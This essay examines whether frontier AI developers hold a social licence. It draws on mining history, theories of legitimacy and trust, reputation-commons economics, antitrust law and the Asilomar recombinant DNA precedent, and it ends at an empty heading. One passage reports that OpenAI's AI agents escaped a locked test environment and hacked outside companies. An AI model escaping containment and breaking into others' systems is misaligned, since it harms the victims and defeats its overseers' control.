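# The social licence of AI development, and whether agreement among developers on safety can sustain public trust

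## Social licence, legitimacy and trust

A social licence is the informal acceptance of an industry's activity by the people it affects. It is separate from legal permission, and the people who give it can withdraw it. The idea developed around mines, forests and chemical works, where companies with valid permits faced opposition from neighbours. Writers on technology have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general AI models.

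These companies compete hard, but they have also begun to agree on precautions. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Such agreements are a form of industry self-regulation, in which an industry's firms set rules for themselves and apply them with little or no legal force. Other industries have tried for decades to keep the public's acceptance with such rules. Whether they succeeded depends partly on what "acceptance" and "trust" mean, and people who use those words have never fully agreed on their meaning.

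### Where the term came from

Most accounts of the social licence begin at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997, where Jim Cooney, then director of international and public affairs at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, argued that a mine needed a social licence as well as a legal one. *The social license to operate* (2019), a history of the term in mining, traces the industry's use of it to that meeting, as does Cooney's own *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*. Mining companies were then working in countries where they could not predict how they would be received. Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conceptualising social licence to operate* that better communications also meant people living near a remote mine could damage a company's reputation on the other side of the world.

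Cooney popularised the phrase but did not coin it. In *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, Vanclay (2026) searched old newspapers, theses and trade journals and found it in a speech by a Shell director in June 1996, in remarks by the head of National Australia Bank that August, and in a doctoral thesis about colleges from the same year. All three used it without explanation, as if it were already familiar. The shorter "licence to operate" is older. Mark Goyder, who ran an inquiry into the future of British companies for the Royal Society of Arts, used it in 1993. He recalled to Vanclay that he had heard it the year before from a former managing director of BP, who described it as an expression current in the extractive industries.

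Goyder wrote that a single company's licence would be affected by the way business as a whole behaved, a point that matters a good deal for AI. Such firms share a reputation because the public cannot tell which of them are careful. Social licence has also been linked to self-regulation for about as long as the phrase has been in use. Goyder expected that companies which took the initiative, and could show results, would more easily avoid regulation. By 1997 the president of the American Forest and Paper Association was defending the industry's self-governance bodies on the ground that the industry was losing its social licence to harvest wood.

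It was less clear what the licence consisted of. In late 1997 the new chief executive of MacMillan Bloedel, a Canadian forestry company, wanted a strategy to improve the company's social licence. Its managers could not find a definition of the term, so they defined it themselves as "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

### A lawful mine that had to close

The Panguna copper mine on Bougainville, an island of Papua New Guinea, is a stark example of a mine that had legal permission but lacked local consent. Its operator worked under an agreement that the Australian colonial administration wrote into law in 1967 and Papua New Guinea's own government renegotiated in 1974. Landowners around the pit objected to the waste in their rivers and to their small share of the revenue. In late 1988 some of them began blowing up the mine's power lines and other installations, and in May 1989 the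 company stopped production, although no court or ministry had withdrawn its legal rights. *Earning a Social Licence to Operate* (Joyce and Thomson, 2000) dates the forced closure to 1988 and treats it as an early case of the "social risk" that mining companies later learned to fear.

It is an extreme case, because the dispute over the mine grew into a war of secession and few industries lose their licence through attacks with explosives. The Ok Tedi mine, on the mainland of the same country, is probably more typical. Sediment from the mine spoiled a long river system, the landowners sued, and the mining company BHP settled out of court in June 1996. That December its deputy chairman, Jerry Ellis, told an Australian newspaper that a company needed a "social licence", meaning broad community consent, and admitted that BHP had not understood all the communities it had to satisfy. Yet the mine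 kept running, and BHP had just won a diamond licence in northern Canada after a two-year public review at which people from the Ok Tedi region spoke against it.

Disapproval stopped one mine, while the owner of the other lost some money and was embarrassed. A model by Stuart and colleagues may help explain the difference. In it, people form a perception of a project from information about it, then judge whether the project is legitimate and its owner trustworthy. Their judgement affects the project only if they act on it and have enough power to influence the outcome. Poor, divided or marginalised communities may reject a project outright and change nothing. Protest against one company may also harm others in its industry by making stricter rules for all of them politically attractive.

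Vanclay writes that protest shows a social licence is missing, but that the absence of protest does not show people have granted one. They may be resigned or badly informed, or they may have nowhere to complain.

### Degrees of acceptance

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants who worked with mining companies, proposed a scale of social licence, although the word "licence" suggests something a company either has or lacks. At the lowest level, the community withholds or withdraws its licence. The next level is acceptance, in which people put up with the project, followed by approval, in which they favour it. At the highest level, psychological identification, they regard the project as partly their own.

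*Big Tech Corporations and AI* (Capasso and Umbrello, 2023) applies the scale of social licence to large technology companies and sets out the threshold a project must cross at each step. Legitimacy, or conformity with the community's norms, takes a project from refusal to acceptance. Credibility takes it from acceptance to approval, when people believe what the company tells them, usually because the two sides have negotiated who is responsible for what. Only the last step, beyond approval, requires trust, a willingness to be exposed to loss through what someone else does.

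*Managing Legitimacy*, a 1995 article by the sociologist Mark Suchman, defines legitimacy roughly as a general belief that an organisation's actions are proper by the norms of the society around it. It identifies three grounds for that belief. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a parent supports a mine because it employs their son. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the activity is right, either because of its results or because the company went about it properly. Cognitive legitimacy hardly involves a judgement. People in an old mining town don't ask whether there should be a pit, because they can't picture the town without one. Suchman thought that legitimacy becomes harder to obtain and manipulate, but also more durable, from the pragmatic to the moral to the cognitive.

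Distinguishing pragmatic from moral legitimacy separates views that a single question about "support" would combine. A person may use an AI system every day because it saves an hour's work, and still think that its maker should not build something more powerful. Pragmatic legitimacy is then high and moral legitimacy low. A safety agreement among developers mainly addresses moral legitimacy, and offers little to someone who objects that the product will take their job.

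### What fair treatment does

*The paths to social licence to operate* (Moffat and Zhang, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure how a community comes to accept a mine. It reports a longitudinal study, which measured people's views more than once, in an Australian mining region. The answers were examined with path analysis, which fits several regression equations together to see whether one thing affects another directly or through a third. If a one-point rise in perceived fairness goes with a rise of *a* points in trust, and a one-point rise in trust goes with a rise of *b* points in acceptance, then the effect of fairness that runs through trust is *a* × *b*.

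How trustworthy residents considered the company depended on how fairly they felt its staff treated them, how good they found their contact with those staff, and how much harm they saw the mine doing to social infrastructure, the services and facilities a community relies on. This trust in turn affected whether they accepted the mine. Moffat and Zhang concluded that a company has to treat people fairly as well as reduce the damage it does.

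This does not quite fit Thomson and Boutilier's scale, where trust comes last and a community can accept or even approve of a project without it. In Moffat and Zhang's results, trust already affects whether people accept the mine at all. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since identifying with a company is much more than believing that it will behave decently. But the disagreement still matters for an industry that people use but do not trust. On the scale, such an industry may have a stable, if grudging, licence, but if Moffat and Zhang are right, its position is weaker than it looks.

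The result has held up in at least one other place. In the master's thesis *On granting a social license to operate*, Kleene (2020) reproduced the model with data from people near a mine in southern Portugal. Kleene then separated trust in the company's integrity from trust in its competence and found that the two had different effects. The mine's benefits also influenced its licence more than its harms did. The distinction between integrity and competence is relevant to AI companies because many people doubt their candour, while few doubt their technical skill.

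It is harder to say whether fairness *causes* trust. People who think well of an institution tend to think well of everything about it, which produces a correlation between fairness and legitimacy in surveys. *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, which used repeated measurements of young offenders, found that their view of police fairness did not predict their later view of police legitimacy. Lasting differences between individuals and their earlier views of the police explained most of the association. Young offenders are an unusual group and policing differs from mining, but the same caution applies. Measuring people repeatedly helps only if the analysis separates differences between people from changes within them, which path analysis does not do by itself.

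Vanclay opposes measuring a social licence because the term is a metaphor for a relationship that keeps changing. This seems too strict, because a survey can record what people thought on a given date, as long as nobody treats the result as the licence itself.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Moffat and Zhang's key variable is how trustworthy residents judged the company to be, and their model does not include how trustworthy it actually was. In principle, a company could improve that judgement by sending friendlier people to the town meeting, without changing its waste dam.

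The philosopher Onora O'Neill has spent much of her career on the gap between trust and trustworthiness. Trust here means a willingness to depend on someone whose conduct one cannot fully check. Trustworthiness means being competent, honest and reliable, whether or not anyone believes it. O'Neill objects that the usual talk of "rebuilding trust" treats more trust as good in itself. In a 2013 lecture she gave the example of Bernard Madoff, an American financier whose clients trusted him while he ran an enormous fraud. People need to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, and they can fail by trusting someone untrustworthy or by distrusting someone trustworthy.

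Raising trust alone therefore does nothing for the people who trust, and it can leave them worse off. Someone who trusts a company stops checking on it, presses less for outside inspection and relies on its product in more important matters. If the company is careless, these changes make the eventual loss larger. Distrusting a reliable source is also harmful, because people go without something useful, as when a parent refuses a safe vaccine.

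O'Neill's remedy is to give people evidence they can use to judge for themselves, and she thinks the most persuasive evidence comes from a party that makes itself vulnerable. Her example is a shop that takes back a pair of socks without asking questions. A frontier developer cannot offer this, because a customer cannot inspect a model and return it if it turns out to be dangerous. The nearest equivalent is probably an independent audit, in which an outside body with access to the evidence checks a company's safety practice. Stuart and colleagues note that people more readily believe sources they regard as unbiased, and give independent technical reports as an example.

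### Whose licence, and for whose benefit

The sharpest critics of social licence study mining. *Social licence and mining* (Owen and Kemp, 2013) re-examines *Breaking New Ground*, an influential 2002 report on the industry's future, and concludes that its talk of social licence was tied to the industry's concern for its own survival. In a later chapter, Owen and Kemp wrote that mining companies had discovered that people wanted their metals but disliked the companies, and that public outrage threatened both their reputations and their hold on their mines. A company with these concerns asks how much opposition to expect and how to keep it below the level that would stop work. That is different from asking what the community wants from the mine, and in Owen and Kemp's view the idea of social licence gave the industry no way to work on that question with the people affected.

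This argument has considerable merit. Goyder's remark about avoiding regulation supports it, and Stuart and colleagues describe companies that claim a licence after defining the issues as purely local and marginalising dissenters. Vanclay accepts that companies misuse the term but thinks it still gives communities some leverage, since a company that says it needs consent has admitted that consent can be refused. A company can misuse the term and still give communities this leverage, so the useful test is whether it has changed anything it would have preferred to leave alone.

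Even for a mine, there is no agreement on who grants the licence. The nearest village has an obvious claim, and people downstream might have one too. Thomson and Boutilier also include distant human rights campaigners among the people whose acceptance counts. There is no rule for what to do when these groups disagree. One scheme that Stuart and colleagues discuss distinguishes between acceptance by the local community, by the market and by society at large.

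AI makes the difficulty much worse because the technology has no single location. A company may train a model in one country, run it in data centres in several others and sell it nearly everywhere. People who have never used it may still lose work to it or be harmed when someone else misuses it. Capasso and Umbrello point to research suggesting that users who rely on the big technology companies tend to resist attempts to regulate them, which can put these users at odds with everyone else. Whereas a village can block the road to a mine, opposition to AI is divided among groups with different complaints. A town can turn down a data centre, customers can cancel their subscriptions and a legislature can pass a ban, but none of them can grant or refuse a licence on behalf of the others.

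## Why AI development might need public consent, and what agreement among developers could add

Developers have practical and moral reasons to seek a social licence, even if nobody can grant or refuse one for AI as a whole. An industry that people will not accept loses places to build, customers and legal freedom. Developers also owe a say to the people they put at risk, including those with no power to obstruct them.

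### What an industry loses without acceptance

The evidence for the practical argument is strongest on where developers can build. Local opponents blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025, according to Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes in *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence* (2026). They also quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said the industry had to earn "social permission" to use so much energy. These disputes resemble the original case of social licence, that of the mine and its neighbours. But the estimate combines delays with refusals, and a company that one town turns away can often build in another.

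The evidence on customers is weaker. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a 'Social License'* cites Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had collected over three billion photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. After the New York Times exposed this in January 2020, several social media companies told Clearview to stop collecting photographs, and the outcry discouraged the use of its software to trace COVID-19 contacts. But Clearview was a small company selling one product that many people found sinister.

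Most AI reaches people less visibly. Someone who applies for a loan may never learn that software screened the application, let alone which company built it. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that people are mostly subject to AI and seldom choose it. Distrust therefore does not lead to lost sales, and it puts little pressure on companies to improve. If they are right, the threat of losing customers is the weakest part of the practical argument.

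In March 2025, Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* warned that one large disaster could destroy AI's social licence. In its account, a serious accident would turn an already worried public against the technology, legislators would impose heavy restrictions, and American development would stall while China's continued. It gives nuclear power as a precedent, citing a statistical analysis that links the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide.

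The comparison is only partly convincing. A fall in construction after an accident may have other causes, such as rising costs. Governments can also stop a reactor much more easily than an AI model, because a reactor stands in one place and needs a permit to run, whereas a company can copy a finished model to another country in hours.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI paused its own training and that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development. The industry continued developing AI. Because the breach injured nobody, it was only a partial test, and it is weak evidence of how people would react to an accident that killed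 thousands. One disaster could perhaps halt AI development, but the nuclear record alone is not enough to show that it would.

### What developers owe to people at risk

Even if the practical argument succeeds, it gives a company a reason only to keep opposition manageable, which was Owen and Kemp's complaint about mining. The moral argument would require more of companies, because it holds that developers expose people to serious risks those people did not choose, and that anyone who imposes a serious risk on others owes them some say in it.

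Knowles and Richards's point about being subject to AI supports the first claim. So does a comparison in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) with a car whose brakes may fail. The defect endangers pedestrians, who never bought the car, as well as the driver.

In the second claim, a say must mean a share in a collective decision, through legislation, consultation or some way to challenge what a company has done. If everyone exposed to a risk could veto it, nobody could drive or fly. A critic can reply that people in a democracy already have such a share because they elect a legislature, and that if the legislature permits AI development, it has consulted the public in the usual way.

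AI companies decide what their models will say, refuse and recommend, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that these private rules now affect public life on a huge scale. The paper separates two questions that engineers tend to merge. One is alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely, and the other is legitimacy, which concerns what right somebody had to set those objectives and whether the people who live under them accept that authority. Even a perfectly benevolent AI system could therefore provoke a crisis of legitimacy.

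Abiri thinks this has already happened once, with social media. The platforms let far more people publish and organise, and people used them enthusiastically while questioning why a handful of companies should set the rules for public speech. Meta, Facebook's owner, responded by creating the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what users may post and publishes its reasons. Such a board can make those decisions fairer, but in Abiri's view it cannot justify Meta's power to set the rules.

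A safety agreement among AI developers would have the same weakness, because private companies would again be writing rules for everyone else. Abiri proposes moving important rules into institutions people already recognise, explaining them in familiar terms, and guaranteeing impartial review of contested decisions.

Like Suchman, however, Abiri treats legitimacy as something that depends on what people believe. People sometimes accept a power that has no right to rule them, so widespread acceptance would not prove that developers had met their obligations to the public. The moral argument has to rest on the risk itself and on how few people can avoid it.

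### Three objections

Use of AI keeps growing even though many people distrust it. This refutes the strong claim that nobody will use AI until they trust it, but it does not show that people consent to the industry's power. A worker whose employer has adopted an AI system counts as a user without having agreed to much. Nor does growing use show that the industry can do without a licence, as some think. Social media also grew quickly, and lawmakers turned against it anyway.

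A second objection is that rival countries will not wait. Axios reported in July 2026 that American companies and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. The worry is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on the precaution. Securing a test environment barely reduces a developer's lead, while pausing all training for a year could reduce it a great deal. The Just Security essay treats the same rivalry as a reason for caution, since a disaster at home might cause the slowdown that lets China pull ahead. Competition from abroad also doesn't cancel the moral claim, because the decision whether to race itself puts people at risk, and they have an interest in how their government makes it.

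Public approval does not make a technology safe, since people can misplace their trust, as O'Neill points out. Consultation can establish how much risk people are prepared to bear, but engineers still have to find out how large the risk is. The case for consent still holds as long as nobody offers consent as a substitute for testing.

### Five firms with one reputation

Developers who want to be careful might still fail to be. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time of writing, describe safety as a collective action problem, in which each company does what suits it best and all of them end up worse off. Care takes time and money, buyers cannot judge how safe a complex system is, and much of the harm from an accident falls on people who are not customers. A company that slows down may also lose the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues admit that this advantage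 may be small or absent, because late entrants can learn from the leader's research, which would weaken the pressure to cut corners.

A shared reputation makes the problem worse, because one firm's failure also damages its rivals, an effect known as a spillover. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called this shared standing a "reputation commons", by analogy with a common pasture that each farmer has an incentive to overgraze. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a drug recall by one company that lowered the combined share price of 50 rivals by 1 per cent. It also reports that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had made them.

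Suppose five firms build similar AI models, and an accident at any one of them costs each of the five $20 million through lost sales and stricter laws. A precaution costs a firm $3 million and cuts the chance of an accident at that firm by 8 percentage points. The firm's expected saving is 0.08 × $20 million = $1.6 million, so it loses $1.4 million by taking the precaution. But the precaution also saves each of the other four firms an expected $1.6 million, so the industry's total expected saving is $8 million, against a cost of $3 million.

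The table gives one firm's expected gain, compared with a world in which nobody takes the precaution.

| | The other four take it | The other four skip it |
|---|---|---|
| This firm takes it | 5 × 1.6 − 3 = 5.0 | 1.6 − 3 = −1.4 |
| This firm skips it | 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 | 0 |

A firm gains 1.4 by skipping the precaution, whatever the other four do. If the others take it, the firm that skips is a free rider, benefiting from the shared reputation without helping to protect it. If all five reason this way, each ends up with 0 instead of the 5 it would have had if all had taken the precaution. An agreement changes this result only if firms expect a penalty of more than 1.4 for breaking it.

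Every firm would take the precaution without an agreement if the public could identify the firm at fault and the whole loss of 100 fell on that firm. The precaution would then cost a firm 3 and save it 8.

The example also shows the limits of an agreement. Suppose each accident costs people outside the industry another 100, and a precaution that reduces risk by the same amount costs 10. It would save the industry 8 and everyone else 8, so society should want it. But five firms that care only about their own losses would leave it out of even a perfectly enforced agreement, because it would cost them more than it saved them.

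### Four ways agreement could help

The most direct benefit is fewer accidents. An agreement can penalise firms that skip precautions, and it can also get developers to share what they know, so that they learn from each other's near misses. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, welcomes the exercise but notes that it covered only models already on public release, which limits how much harm it could have prevented.

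Agreement can also protect the shared reputation, sometimes without making anyone safer. Barnett and King suggest that people infer less from an accident when a company has already explained its risks to them. In their study of American chemical companies, an industry programme reduced the financial damage that one member's accident did to other firms. Yet Lenox (2003) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that members of the same programme cut their toxic emissions no faster than other companies. The two results are compatible because emissions and accidents are different things, but together they show that an industry's reputation can recover without a matching improvement in its conduct.

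A third possibility is that membership signals which firms are careful. According to Barnett and King, this requires that careless firms lose more than they gain by joining, while careful firms still benefit. A credible outsider, usually an auditor, must also check compliance, and the public must be able to reward or punish firms individually. The chemical programme had no such auditor, and Lenox found that dirtier firms tended to join it, apparently for cover. If every frontier developer signs an agreement, membership won't distinguish careful firms from careless ones, so auditors would have to publish results for each company.

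A signal that sets careful firms apart is somewhat at odds with protecting a reputation that all firms share. Careful firms gain because people stop judging them by their rivals, and careless rivals lose the protection of the shared reputation. Firms that expect to look bad will therefore prefer an agreement that reassures the public about all firms together.

Finally, once a company has published a written agreement, employees, journalists and judges can compare its conduct with what it promised. MIT Sloan Management Review makes this point about Google's published AI principles. But Lenox notes that a firm in court can also use its adherence to an industry code as evidence of proper care, even if its record is worse than the norm. A vague code might therefore protect companies more than the public.

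### Cartels, capture and the lowest standard

Competitors who agree to hold back may be preventing an accident or cheating their customers, and outsiders can't always tell which. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

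Felstead applies this law to Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal that developers pause work when a model shows dangerous abilities. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause.

| Arrangement | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because it resembles a restriction of output |
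| Each developer contracts with the same auditor, whose findings can make all of them pause | Still a risk, though independent tests help the case for the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None |

Good intentions may not protect an agreement among AI developers in court. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a Supreme Court case in which engineers argued that price competition between them was unsafe. The court rejected the argument as an attack on a policy that Congress had already chosen. It would probably reject a similar argument from AI companies that agreed on a minimum price to pay for safety research.

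Courts may soon have to decide whether AI developers can legally agree to slow development. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to do so. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, but object to companies replacing individual accountability with collective restraint.

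The plaintiffs' evidence comes almost entirely from public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company did not need to wait for one. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs say in their complaint that no waiver exists, and they treat the companies' discussion of the legal risk as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. Developers need to negotiate openly if the public is to trust the result, but what they say openly can be used as evidence against them. Sharing test methods and accident reports is probably legally safer than agreeing on a pace of development.

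A different danger is capture, in which firms shape rules to serve themselves at the public's expense. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* then argued that Amodei's fears were convenient for Anthropic's business.

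The suspicion is fair, because testing costs that a large company hardly notices can put a small competitor out of business. But a rule can favour large companies and still prevent accidents, and outsiders cannot know Amodei's motives, so it is more useful to look at the rule itself. A rule that covers only the most powerful models and uses tests written by an independent body gives its sponsors less room to exclude competitors than one that covers every model and lets the largest companies design the tests.

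Agreements that need everyone's consent also tend to settle at what the least willing firm will accept. Leaving that firm out may not solve the problem. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its weakest member. Negotiators must then choose between a strict agreement that omits the most careless firm and a loose one that includes it. Standards can also slip after everyone has signed. Lenox describes how firms already protected by membership have a reason to spend less on precautions, so what counts as "best practice" gradually declines.

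Outside pressure can counter this. Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. An industry that uses an agreement to remove the threat of regulation may therefore weaken the pressure that made the agreement work.

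### Five questions to ask of any agreement

1. What does it require? A promise to test "responsibly" permits almost anything. A useful requirement names the test, the result that counts as dangerous and the action that must follow. It should also demand something firms would not do anyway. In the example of the five firms, a precaution costing 1 would need no agreement, since it saves each firm 1.6.

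2. Whom does it bind? Suppose the precaution cuts each firm's yearly risk of an accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and that accidents at different firms are independent. If all five take it, the chance of at least one accident falls from 41 per cent to about 10 per cent. If one firm stays out, the chance is 17 per cent.

3. Who checks? Knowles and Richards think companies that certify themselves cannot earn public trust, however sincere they are. They want outside auditors with the skill to examine AI systems and the authority to act on what they find. King likewise observes that the more successful industry programmes often use third parties.

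4. What does a breach cost? The penalty has to allow for breaches that nobody discovers. If auditors catch half of them, a penalty in the example must exceed 2.8 to outweigh the 1.4 a firm gains by cheating. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 14. Lenox points out that fines by a trade association are likely to raise antitrust concerns, and that a member facing punishment can simply leave. Large penalties may therefore need a law behind them.

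5. What can the public see or decide? Publishing audit results would let people see how each company behaves. Giving them a decision is rarer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated developers' safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond. It gave xAI, now SpaceXAI, zero for public consultation, having found no evidence that the company had asked people what level of risk they would accept. Many organisations recommend involving the public. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counted 16 whose guidance encourages participation as a way to increase public understanding and trust. A developer that followed such advice would have to ask before it had settled its limits, while the answer could still change them.

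## Recombinant DNA research: scientists agreed on precautions before any accident

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some of them began to worry about what the altered organisms might do outside a laboratory. They stopped the experiments that worried them most and agreed among themselves on safety rules before anything had gone wrong. But ordinary citizens had no real say until 1976, when the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

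### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled from more than one source. To make it, researchers cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that split the chain at particular points. One of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it cuts fit together. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used it to join genes from two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to each other. They put the result into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the new DNA as it multiplied. According to Distillations' history *An Absolute Good?* (2025), the biochemist Paul Berg said the method "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

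*E. coli* was the main reason for concern. Many strains live in people's intestines and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a new gene could in principle spread widely. In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the experiment. Donald Fredrickson was not a neutral historian, because he ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, when it issued its rules on this work.

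### A voluntary pause

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight other scientists published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

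No law required the pause, yet scientists observed it everywhere, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They probably found it easier to comply because the pause covered only some experiments and was likely to end with the planned meeting. It still disrupted some scientists' work. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, set aside studies of the polio virus, and Roy Curtiss, who had not signed, promised to stop experiments already under way.

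### The Asilomar conference

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 molecular biologists attended, some 90 of them American, and Berg made the final decisions on whom to invite. A few lawyers also came, along with 16 journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that some large companies sent scientists, while China and the global South had nobody there.

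The public had no representative either. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, circulated a letter arguing that biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the pause should last until the public had a part in the decision. Fredrickson reports that the conference never formally discussed the letter.

The biologists spent most of three days on technical talks and disagreed about nearly every category of risk. On the third evening the lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that weighing the risks against the benefits was up to society. Roger Dworkin explained how the courts might hold them liable for an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor could end up in charge of the rules. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote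 a statement overnight, and the next day all but four or five of those present accepted it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against it. So did Cohen, who objected to approving a text without seeing its final wording.

The main principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

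| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
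| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, weakened host bacteria |
| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

The weakened hosts were a second barrier in case the first failed. Biologists would breed bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to share improved strains freely, which gave poorer laboratories one less reason to use riskier strains. They also agreed that some experiments should wait, including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and with toxin genes.

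These rules were much more specific than a promise to act responsibly. A scientist could look up a planned experiment in the statement and see what precautions it required. The day after the conference ended, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and the NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Most of the field depended on public grants, so few researchers could ignore the rules without risking their funding, but companies that paid for their own research were free to ignore them.

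### Cambridge asks its own citizens

The scientists left Asilomar believing they had calmed the public, but Time's *Doomsday* reported that newspapers that had barely covered the subject then began printing frightening headlines. Two months later, Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing on the research. The pause itself may have added to the alarm. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took the scientists' acceptance of limits as a sign that the work must be dangerous.

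The Cambridge city council held hearings in June and July 1976 on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked the university, warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the laboratory. A recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows him telling the scientists to stop using abbreviations because most people in the room were laypeople. When councillors asked whether the risk was zero, the scientists answered in probabilities, which reassured few people.

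The council voted five to four to ask for a three-month "good faith" halt to experiments in the two highest of the four NIH containment classes, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the halt by about four months. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a doctor, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. They also staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research.

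The board unanimously recommended letting the work resume under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. On 7 February 1977 the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. Vellucci, who had failed to get a ban, voted for it.

The ordinance applied the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever funded it. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the institution. Laboratories had to monitor workers for escaped organisms and report unusual illnesses. A city committee could inspect laboratories, and a breach could bring a fine of $200 a day and closure. The council banned the most hazardous class of work. If the NIH later lowered the containment level required for an experiment, a laboratory still needed the city committee's approval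 to use the lower level.

The citizens' board accepted most of what the scientists had already proposed. Its review was more than a formality, because it could have recommended a ban, which the mayor wanted. No poll measured residents' opinions before and after the review, so the change in the council's vote is the best evidence in this case that a public process made the research more acceptable.

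It also lasted. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council had recalled the board to consider commercial manufacture. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Sam Lipson, who chairs its biosafety committee, thinks clear local rules helped to attract them. Lipson has an interest in that view, and Harvard and MIT surely attracted them too, but the ordinance plainly did not drive the industry away.

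### Why the rules became looser

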